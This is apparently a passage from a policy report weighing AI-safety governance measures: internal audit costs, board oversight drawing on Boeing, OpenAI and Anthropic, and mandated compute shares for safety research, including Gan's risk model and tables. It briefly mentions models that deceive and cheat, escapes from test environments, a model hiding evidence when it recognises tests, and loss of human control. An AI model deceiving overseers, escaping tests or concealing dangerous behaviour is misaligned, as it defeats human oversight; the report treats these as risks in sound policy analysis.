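No one has measured what internal audit of safety would cost an AI developer. The nearest figures are for complying with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Section 404 requires managers of listed companies to assess their companies' controls over financial reporting. Larger companies must also pay an outside auditor to check that assessment.

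The US Government Accountability Office's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025) reports that, in a sample of 96 companies, audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13%, when a company lost its exemption from the outside check. Fees then generally levelled off. The sample does not represent all companies, and the figure excludes staff time. An older survey suggests that auditors' fees make up almost half of the total cost of Section 404, so the total may be about $440,000. That is 0.09% of the $500 million in revenue at which SB 53's full duties begin.

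In the last section's example, a test was worth $5 million on average if managers always acted on a serious result. An audit costing $440,000 would pay for itself if it raised the share of serious results they act on by nine percentage points.

Some companies pay far more for the outside check. Arcutis, a maker of skin treatments founded in 2016, has spent $11 million on it so far, according to Thomson Reuters' *House panel revisits Sarbanes-Oxley as smaller companies cite rising burdens*. Researchers told the House Financial Services Committee (2025) that the requirement may reduce innovation at young companies, whatever their size. Frontier developers are large but mostly young, so they could lose more from reduced innovation than from the auditors' bills.

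The benefits are less certain than the costs. GAO examined 100 companies that had to correct their published accounts. Of those exempt from the outside check, 73% reported ineffective controls and serious weaknesses, compared with 59% of the others. In a sample this small, the difference could easily be due to chance. Because the sample includes only companies that had to make corrections, it also doesn't show how often each kind of company makes errors. At the House hearing, Cunningham of the University of Delaware pointed out that "compliance is not the same as accuracy", because a company with strong controls can still misreport its finances. An AI developer could likewise have excellent safety paperwork even though its model is dangerous.

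AI companies can reduce the cost of internal audits by choosing what to audit. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, rate audits of models as the most expensive and disruptive kind, and the quickest to go out of date. Audits of governance, which examine who makes decisions and how concerns reach them, are cheap and stay valid longer. A yearly audit of models would also be too slow, since Gomez and colleagues put the interval between major releases at roughly 110 days, and three models could come out between audits. However, governance audits can confirm that a worrying test result would reach the board, but not that the test would detect a problem in the first place.

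### Boeing's two failures

Two Boeing 737 Max airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Shareholders sued the directors, and in 2021 a Delaware judge allowed the case to proceed. The shareholders alleged that the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety and no regular time for discussing it. The audit committee oversaw risk, but it concentrated on financial risk and largely left out aircraft safety.

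In August 2019 Boeing's board created a committee for aerospace safety. In January 2024 a panel blew out of the side of a nearly new 737 Max in flight. Investigators found that workers had removed the panel at the factory and not refitted four bolts, and Boeing could not produce a record of the work. Nobody knows how many faults the committee has helped prevent, so the accident does not prove that it was useless. But directors who meet a few times a year rely on records from the factory floor, and this work had none. An AI company's directors would have the same difficulty if engineers did not log faults.

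### OpenAI, Anthropic and the rules

OpenAI's board had great power but could not uphold its decision to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023. The directors reportedly felt that Altman had withheld important information and even lied to them, though Schuett warns that many details are not public. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, Altman returned within days, and most of the directors who had voted for the dismissal left the board. Schuett finds it difficult to tell whether internal audit would have changed anything. An auditor's findings might at least have given the directors something to show employees and investors, who heard very little about the reasons for the dismissal.

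Soon afterwards, OpenAI published a safety framework that lets the board overrule senior management on certain decisions. In September 2024, it made its Safety and Security Committee an independent board committee, chaired by the computer scientist Zico Kolter, with the power to delay a release. When OpenAI restructured its business in October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained commitments that preserved the committee's power to halt a release.

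The committee therefore existed when, according to the New York Times report, OpenAI's staff raised security concerns months before the attack on Hugging Face. If the warnings did not reach the committee, it needed a better source of information. If they did, the company failed to prevent the attack even though the committee's members had the authority to act.

Anthropic has tried to protect safety decisions through how it chooses directors. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, can elect and remove some board members. According to Schuett (2024), the board must approve changes to Anthropic's safety framework. The trust could support directors who delay a profitable model, but it acts mainly through appointments, which are a slow way to influence a decision about an imminent release.

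Anthropic has also been a listed company since November 2026. It is far too large to be exempt from Sarbanes-Oxley's outside check, which will apply after a transition period for new listings. That check covers financial reporting and would not show whether a safety test was sound. Listing also brings shareholders who may object to a costly delay. Because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, its directors can weigh the public interest against those shareholders' returns, but they must decide for themselves how to balance the two.

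Published frameworks suggest that most developers' risk governance needs substantial improvement. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave twelve companies a median score of 20% for risk governance, with Anthropic highest at 49% and Cohere lowest at 7%. Eight companies scored zero for having an executive risk officer, and seven scored zero for internal audit. Some may have arrangements they do not describe publicly, so the scores are better evidence about disclosure than about practice.

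The law requires little of boards. CSIS found four duties common to all nine sets of rules it compared, and none of the four concerns the board. SB 53 requires large developers to describe their internal governance practices but does not prescribe any. The EU Code goes further. Gomez and colleagues explain that signatories must assign responsibility for checking whether their risk management is adequate, and report the results to the board or an equivalent body. Each company can choose who does the checking, and could use outside auditors for some of it. Brundage and colleagues propose that outside auditors give boards their full reports even when the public sees only a summary.

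### Delay and divided responsibility

Oversight slows decisions. OpenAI spent six months on safety research and testing before it released GPT-4 in 2023, and Schuett thinks internal auditors would probably have found flaws in some of the methods. Repeating the work could have added weeks or months. Schuett argues that such a delay might also have benefited the company, since rushed releases can be expensive. Alphabet lost $100 billion in market value, or 9%, after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. This is a useful example of how caution can benefit a company commercially, but a fall in share price is a poor measure of harm to society, and a risk committee might not have caught the mistakes.

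Adding reviewers can also make each one less careful. Critics of the three lines of defence say that "when there are several people in charge—no one really is". Suppose one careful reviewer misses 40% of serious faults. Two equally careful reviewers working independently would together miss 16%. But if each relaxes because the other is there, and misses 70%, together they would miss 49%, more than the one careful reviewer would miss alone. A company can reduce this danger by making one executive accountable for each release and by not letting auditors make decisions they will later check.

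Box-ticking takes time away from judgement, as it did in the bank chairs' meetings. A regulator could limit it by asking for evidence of a few difficult decisions instead of a long list of completed procedures. Conflict is harder to avoid, because a board that never disagrees with managers is probably not overseeing them. Agreeing in advance on what would stop a release makes disagreements less personal and gives employees a reason to accept the outcome.

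### An adviser or a veto

An advisory committee of five outside experts, each working 20 days a year, would cost only $160,000 at the $200 an hour assumed earlier, but managers can ignore it or fail to consult it. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) gives the example of Axon, which makes Tasers and police cameras. In 2022 the company announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without first consulting its AI ethics board. Most of the members resigned, and the board effectively ceased to operate after three years. The resignations drew public attention to the plan, which is about the most that advisers without other powers can achieve.

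An advisory committee is low-regret if it can demand documents, speak to staff without managers present and require a written reply that goes to the directors. Without these rights, it wastes a little money if the risks turn out to be small, and if they turn out to be severe it could do harm by reassuring people who would otherwise have asked for a body with real authority.

A board's mistakes do more harm if it can block releases. In the invented units of the testing tables, the delay from compulsory government approval causes society a loss of 9 per release. If directors needlessly block one release in ten, with the same loss each time, the average loss is 0.9 per release. If their power to block also prevents 10 units of severe harm that managers would have allowed, it is worth having when the chance of a severe future is above 9%. If they needlessly block only one release in fifty, that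 threshold falls below 2%.

Such a power is therefore low-regret for society, provided that directors use it rarely, decide quickly, receive reports directly from a risk officer and auditors, and have enough expertise to understand those reports. It could be no-regret if it prevented enough ordinary failures, such as data leaks and faulty products, to outweigh the needless delays, but nobody has measured this at an AI company. The case is weaker for the developer, because it bears the lost sales while much of the avoided harm would have fallen on others.

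A law that only requires boards to have a risk committee does not meet the criteria. Dodd-Frank imposed this requirement on banks, and researchers have found no reduction in risk to justify the directors' time. Lawmakers who want effective board oversight would do better to require safety auditors to report to the directors, and directors to record their reasons whenever they approve a release against the auditors' advice.

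## A fixed share of computing power for safety research

An internal audit of safety controls might cost a developer about $440,000 a year. Setting aside computing power for safety research can cost thousands of times as much. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, by the economist Li Gan, cites company accounts showing that Anthropic spent $5.56 billion on computing and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026. At that rate, moving ten percentage points of Anthropic's computing power to safety research would divert about $2.2 billion worth a year from customers and from work on stronger models. Supporters therefore can't defend such a measure on the grounds that it would cost little if it proved unnecessary.

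Safety research tries to understand and control models, for example by finding out why a model deceives its users. Capability research makes models stronger. Both need the same chips that produce answers and code for paying customers.

### OpenAI's pledge of 20%

In July 2023 OpenAI pledged that over the next four years it would use 20% of the computing power it had secured by then for research on controlling AI far more capable than people. It disbanded the team responsible less than a year later, after the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024. Leike complained publicly that the team had struggled to get computing power.

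Even if OpenAI had kept its pledge, the pledged share of its computing power would have shrunk, because the pledge covered a fixed amount instead of a percentage of a growing total. If a company's computing power doubles every six months, 20% of what it has today will be 5% of the total in a year and less than 0.1% in four years. The pledge also included no way for outsiders to check whether the team was getting what OpenAI had promised.

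Companies have only begun to publish the share of computing power they use for safety research. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) gives Anthropic's estimate for the week of 13 to 20 July. The estimate depends on staff labelling their work as best they can. It is also a share of research computing only, so safety's share of the company's total computing power was smaller.

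OpenAI is using a large amount of computing power for another safety purpose. After the attack on Hugging Face, it paused some training and introduced new monitoring, which it says adds about 20% to its computing needs (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). A developer can evidently devote that much computing power to safety when it sees a reason to. But monitoring protects the company immediately, whereas research may take years to help and may help its rivals just as much.

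### Proposals to pace the frontier

In late July 2026, soon after OpenAI disclosed the attack, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter on "pacing the frontier", which means deliberately slowing the development of the most capable models. They wrote that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone (quoted in Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates*). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the necessary technical and legal tools. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, points out that they asked the government to prepare for a slowdown, not to begin one. Preparation requires far smaller sacrifices, and could be low-regret even if a slowdown is not.

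Anthropic's chief executive went further in September, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. Today's models can deceive, cheat and attack computers, so researchers can study those faults directly. Amodei thinks an extra year or two of this work, before models reach critical levels of ability, could greatly reduce the risk.

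Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, proposes legislation that would include speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves. At the same time, Amodei announced a six-week delay to pretraining, the first main stage of building a model, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026). Earlier that month, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) had reported that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as the year before, so an executive's wish to slow down evidently does not slow the company by itself.

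*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), from the AI Futures Project, a research group that publishes AI forecasts, suggests that the law could require developers to devote at least 70% of their computing power to outside customers and at least 25% to safety research. That would leave at most 5% for everything else, including capability research. Companies would also have to publish the code and results of their safety research, with limited exceptions. A company would then gain little by disguising capability research as safety research, because its rivals could read the results, so auditors would not need to judge whether each project was really about safety. Lifland and colleagues call the proposals tentative and say they spent most of a week on them.

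*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), a later version from the same group, concentrates on limiting capability research. In its example, capability research falls from 64% to 19% of computing power, while customers' share rises from 19% to 51% and the share for research that does not advance capabilities, including safety research, rises from 4% to 11%. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap on capability research from January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion" (a very rapid acceleration of AI research by AI itself) by a year. They think a year is most likely too short to prevent AI systems from taking over, and would use it to negotiate something more durable.

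### How Gan's model works

Gan calculates how much a larger safety share would reduce the risk and who should give up the computing power. The model starts when AI can automate coding and ends when AI outperforms top human experts, which takes 18 months at full speed. The developer gives 50% of its computing power to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. Its total computing power doubles every six months.

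The share of computing power used for capability research determines the speed of progress, with diminishing returns. Halving that share slows progress at any given moment to about 71% of what it would have been and delays the end of the period by 4.1 months.

The danger is a permanent loss of human control over AI. Every month with a dangerous model adds some risk, and so does every step to a stronger one. Slower progress therefore adds some risk, because the developer spends longer at each level, but it also gives safety researchers more time before the next level. If H is the total hazard accumulated over the period, the probability of catastrophe is

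P = 1 − e^(−H)

At full speed Gan sets P at 75%, which corresponds to an H of 1.39.

Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces all later hazard in the same proportion. Half of the learning continues without any dedicated computing power, for example because staff learn from models already in use. The other half depends on the square root of the safety share s:

learning speed compared with full speed = ½ + ½ √(s ÷ 5%)

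Doubling the share from 5% to 10% therefore speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

In the main case, a regulator limits customers' losses to 11.5% of the value of the services they would have received over the 18 months, or about two months' worth. Gan assumes that this value is also proportional to the square root of customers' share of computing power, so if their share falls from 45% to i, they lose a fraction 1 − √(i ÷ 45%) of the value. Under the 11.5% limit, their share can fall to 35.2%, which lets safety research rise to 14.8%. The regulator also forbids any policy that delays a level of capability by more than 12 months, since a rival might overtake the developer.

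| Probability of catastrophe at full speed | With a fixed 14.8% safety share | With a safety share that starts high and falls |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 57.7% | 51.0% |
| 25% | 16.3% | 13.8% |
| 10% | 6.3% | 5.3% |
| 5% | 3.1% | 2.6% |

Gan's main result, a fall in risk from 75% to 51% or from 25% to 14%, requires a share that changes over time. The developer starts with more than a third of its computing power in safety research and lowers the share in stages, returning to 5% around month 15. Starting high helps because knowledge gained early protects against more of the later danger, and because computing power is worth less to customers early on, when there is less of it and the models are weaker. Under a law that fixed one percentage, customers would lose as much, and the risk would be almost seven points higher in the first row.

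Neither version makes AI safe if the starting risk is 75%. A fixed share at customers' expense would leave a 31% chance of catastrophe even if customers gave up 69% of the value of their services.

In these results, customers supply all the extra computing power, so every new model arrives on schedule. Taking it from capability research instead gives safety researchers more time but makes customers wait longer for better models. Under the 11.5% limit, Gan finds that capability research is the better source if it starts with more than about 64% of computing power, because a small cut then causes little delay. According to Anthropic's accounts, at least 73% of its computing spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers, so Gan concludes that Anthropic should take the computing power from capability research. However, that 73% includes free users and safety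 work, so capability research's share could be below 64%.

### Choosing a share before the facts are known

These figures depend on how productive safety research is, which nobody knows. Gan estimated it from a judgement that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the risk from 75% to 40%. To find a share that would do well even if that judgement is wrong, Gan uses minimax regret, which picks the option with the smallest maximum regret.

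The calculation covers 13 versions of how safety research might work. In some, the research is only a quarter or half as productive as in the main case. In others, half of the protection from early knowledge is gone by the time models reach expert level, or the danger continues after the 18 months. Some versions also include "spillover", in which safety work also makes models more capable.

Gan tries 11,804 ways of dividing the computing power, in steps of half a percentage point, and keeps those that respect both of the regulator's limits in all 13 versions. For each version, Gan finds the division the regulator would choose if they knew that version was true. The regret of any other division is how much higher its probability of catastrophe is, in percentage points.

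The table shows the chosen divisions. It has two sets of rows because capability research no longer needs its computing power once the period ends, and customers may or may not be able to use that power.

| Most that customers may lose | Can customers use the freed computing power? | Capability research / safety / customers | Largest regret, in points | Largest regret without spillover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
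| 11.5% | Yes | 50 / 14.5 / 35.5 | 5.90 | 0.00 |
| 34.5% | Yes | 49.5 / 30.5 / 20 | 6.52 | 0.28 |
| 69.1% | Yes | 36.5 / 41.5 / 22 | 7.78 | 0.17 |
| 11.5% | No | 41 / 14 / 45 | 4.86 | 0.15 |
| 34.5% | No | 29.5 / 27 / 43.5 | 7.37 | 0.10 |
| 69.1% | No | 21.5 / 41 / 37.5 | 8.36 | 0.17 |

Without spillover, a regulator loses almost nothing by committing early to a fixed share of computing power for safety research. The limit on customers' losses allows the same divisions of computing power whether or not the research is productive, and nearly the same division is best in every version.

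In the versions with spillover, each unit of safety computing also does a fifth as much for capability as a unit of capability research. Better models arrive sooner and customers lose less, so an informed regulator could set aside more for safety research without breaking the limit. A regulator who has to commit in advance cannot, because the larger share would break the limit if there turned out to be no spillover. The regret of 5.90 points comes from setting aside too little for safety, not from safety research backfiring. It arises in a version where safety research also benefits from the growing stock of computing power. The fixed share leaves a 36.2% risk there, while an informed regulator could have reached 30.3%.

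A policy can also have low regret and barely work. If safety research is only a quarter as productive as in the main case, the division in the first row has no regret, but it lowers the risk only from 97.9% to 96.8%. Mogensen and Thorstad's objection to regret applies here, because there is nothing to regret about a disaster that no available option could have prevented.

Spillover would also be hard to police. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, note that the simplest reliable definition would count everything an AI company does as capability work. They propose a narrower definition so that companies can still use their remaining computing power for safety, but they would rather misclassify harmless work as capability research than let capability research pass as safety. Some useful safety projects would therefore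 count against a company's limit.

### If the risk turns out to be small

None of Gan's 13 versions is a small-risk future, since the probability of catastrophe at full speed is above 51% in all of them. Adding a version with no risk would not help, because Gan measures regret only in percentage points of catastrophe. A 5% safety share and a 40% share would both have zero regret in that version, although customers would be much worse off with the 40% share. The low regrets in the table therefore do not make a fixed share a low-regret measure in the climate planners' sense.

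The services customers lose also have to count. In the main case, devoting a fixed 14.8% of computing power to safety research reduces the hazard by about 38%. When the risk is small, the probability of catastrophe therefore falls by about the same proportion, but customers still lose two months' worth of services.

If a catastrophe did only as much damage as losing five years of AI services, the share would be worthwhile when the risk at full speed was above about 1%. If it did only as much damage as losing the 18 months of services, the risk would have to be above about 35%. Losing control of AI permanently would presumably be far worse than either, which puts the threshold well below 1%. The share is still a pure loss for someone who thinks the risk is effectively zero.

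The 1% figure makes the measure look better than it should in one respect. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months for all five years, so most of the value comes in the fifth year and two months' worth of early services looks tiny by comparison. The figure also depends on the assumed productivity of safety research.

Safety research might make up for some of the loss by improving ordinary products. Research on why models deceive people or ignore instructions could make those products more reliable, and customers would benefit from getting better models sooner even if the risks from AI turned out to be small. Nobody has shown that these gains would fully offset the loss. If they did, developers would already have a commercial reason to do much more safety research.

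A plan like Larsen and Dean's would distribute the loss differently. Customers would at first have much more computing power, because most of what was diverted from capability research would go to them. But they would later wait perhaps a year longer for better models. If those models would have helped to cure diseases, people could die because of the delay. Amodei, who supports pacing, writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

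### Would rivals gain?

Critics of a mandatory share worry that it would help those who don't have to obey it. Gan's results offer little evidence on this because the model contains only one developer, which is regulated, and represents its rivals by a 12-month limit on delay. That limit never affects the main results, in which the longest delay is five and a half months. Gan also assumes that the regulator can see how the developer uses every chip and can enforce the division.

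A developer that took computing power away from its customers would lose some of them to competitors, who could spend the extra revenue on capability research. One that cut its own capability research instead would fall behind. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the problem as a prisoner's dilemma, in which all the companies might be better off if all of them slowed, but each is worse off if it slows alone. A binding rule for every American developer would solve this within the United States.

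A fixed share would not bind Chinese developers. Amodei rejects a full pause partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Lifland and colleagues reply that slowing frontier development in the United States would slow China too, since Chinese companies train models on the output of American ones and the technology they could steal would be less advanced. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that the United States has other ways to hold China back and enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions. These replies are persuasive for a delay of a few months but weaker for one of several years, during which Chinese developers could learn to do without American models.

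Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, is suspicious for a different reason. Amodei called for a slower race when his company was winning, and Karpf doubts that the industry should regulate itself. Equal percentages would tend to preserve the companies' current ranking, because the company with the most computing power would still do the most capability research. This is a reason to have public officials set the shares, but it does not show that fixed shares would be a mistake.

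### Does the criterion exclude what matters most?

As critics say, a large fixed share is not a no-regret measure. Winter and Bullock want governments to prepare without burdening companies, so they would leave a measure like this for later.

Supporters can answer that a test which admits only measures with little downside selects them for their value in a safe world, so the resulting list may be hopelessly inadequate in a dangerous one. In the earlier table of invented figures, the incident log gained 8 units in the severe future, while a long halt gained 100. Larsen and Dean doubt that even a year's delay would be enough. Mowshowitz calls the best practices Anthropic hopes to spread through the industry "woefully inadequate". Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* will do little to reassure anyone who shares that view. It includes a return to the openness of 2020, when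 OpenAI published details of how it had built GPT-3. Publishing such details helps outside researchers, but they would still need chips to test their ideas.

The supporters have the stronger argument, up to a point. Rejecting every practice that fails the test would repeat the American position in the climate talks. But supporters of a fixed share still have to argue about the size of the risk. They cannot avoid that by citing the fixed share's small regret in a model where the risk always exceeds 50%.

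### Disclosure, triggers and permanent shares

A developer could publish how it divides its computing power without changing that division. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) proposes regular reports that outside auditors would check. Lifland argues that almost any limit on AI research needs such reports, because a company could otherwise do forbidden work on unmonitored chips. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic has proposed publishing how it divides its own computing power.

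Audited disclosure of the share of computing power spent on safety research is probably low-regret. Outsiders would have known whether OpenAI was keeping its 2023 pledge, and legislators could use the figures to decide whether a minimum share is necessary. If AI risk turned out to be small, companies would have lost accountants' and engineers' time and perhaps some commercial secrecy. Disclosure would take some work, since Anthropic manages its computing power as a single pool and doesn't routinely track it by task, and nobody has published an estimate of the cost.

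Governments could also agree on a share now and impose it only if a danger sign appears. IFP, an American think tank, proposes this kind of "if-then" rule for automated AI research. If the research crossed a risk threshold, the government would give companies incentives to move resources to serving customers or to safety. If the risk turned out to be small, the research might never cross the threshold, and the rule would impose almost no burden.

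Such a rule depends on a well-chosen trigger. *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026) would require a 25% safety share once models reach 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined benchmark score. GPT-6 Astra scores 169. The AI Futures Project expects AI to outperform top experts at about 210, the point at which Gan's 18 months end. By then, the best schedule in Gan's model has already returned safety research to 5%, because little danger remains for new knowledge to reduce. ptd concedes that the trigger is late but argues that companies might accept it.

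Another fault of a trigger based on capability alone is that it would take effect even if models were extremely capable and perfectly safe. Also requiring evidence of danger, such as repeated escapes from test environments, would reduce the chance of reserving computing power unnecessarily. But a model that recognises tests might hide that evidence until late. A conditional share could be low-regret if the trigger came early in the period Gan describes and regulators could lift the requirement when the evidence improved.

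Permanently reserving around 15% of computing power for safety research, whatever the evidence, is neither no-regret nor low-regret, because losing two months' worth of AI services would substantially harm society if the danger never existed. It is still a reasonable precaution for anyone who thinks that the chance of losing control of AI is more than a small fraction of 1% and that safety research works about as well as Gan assumes.
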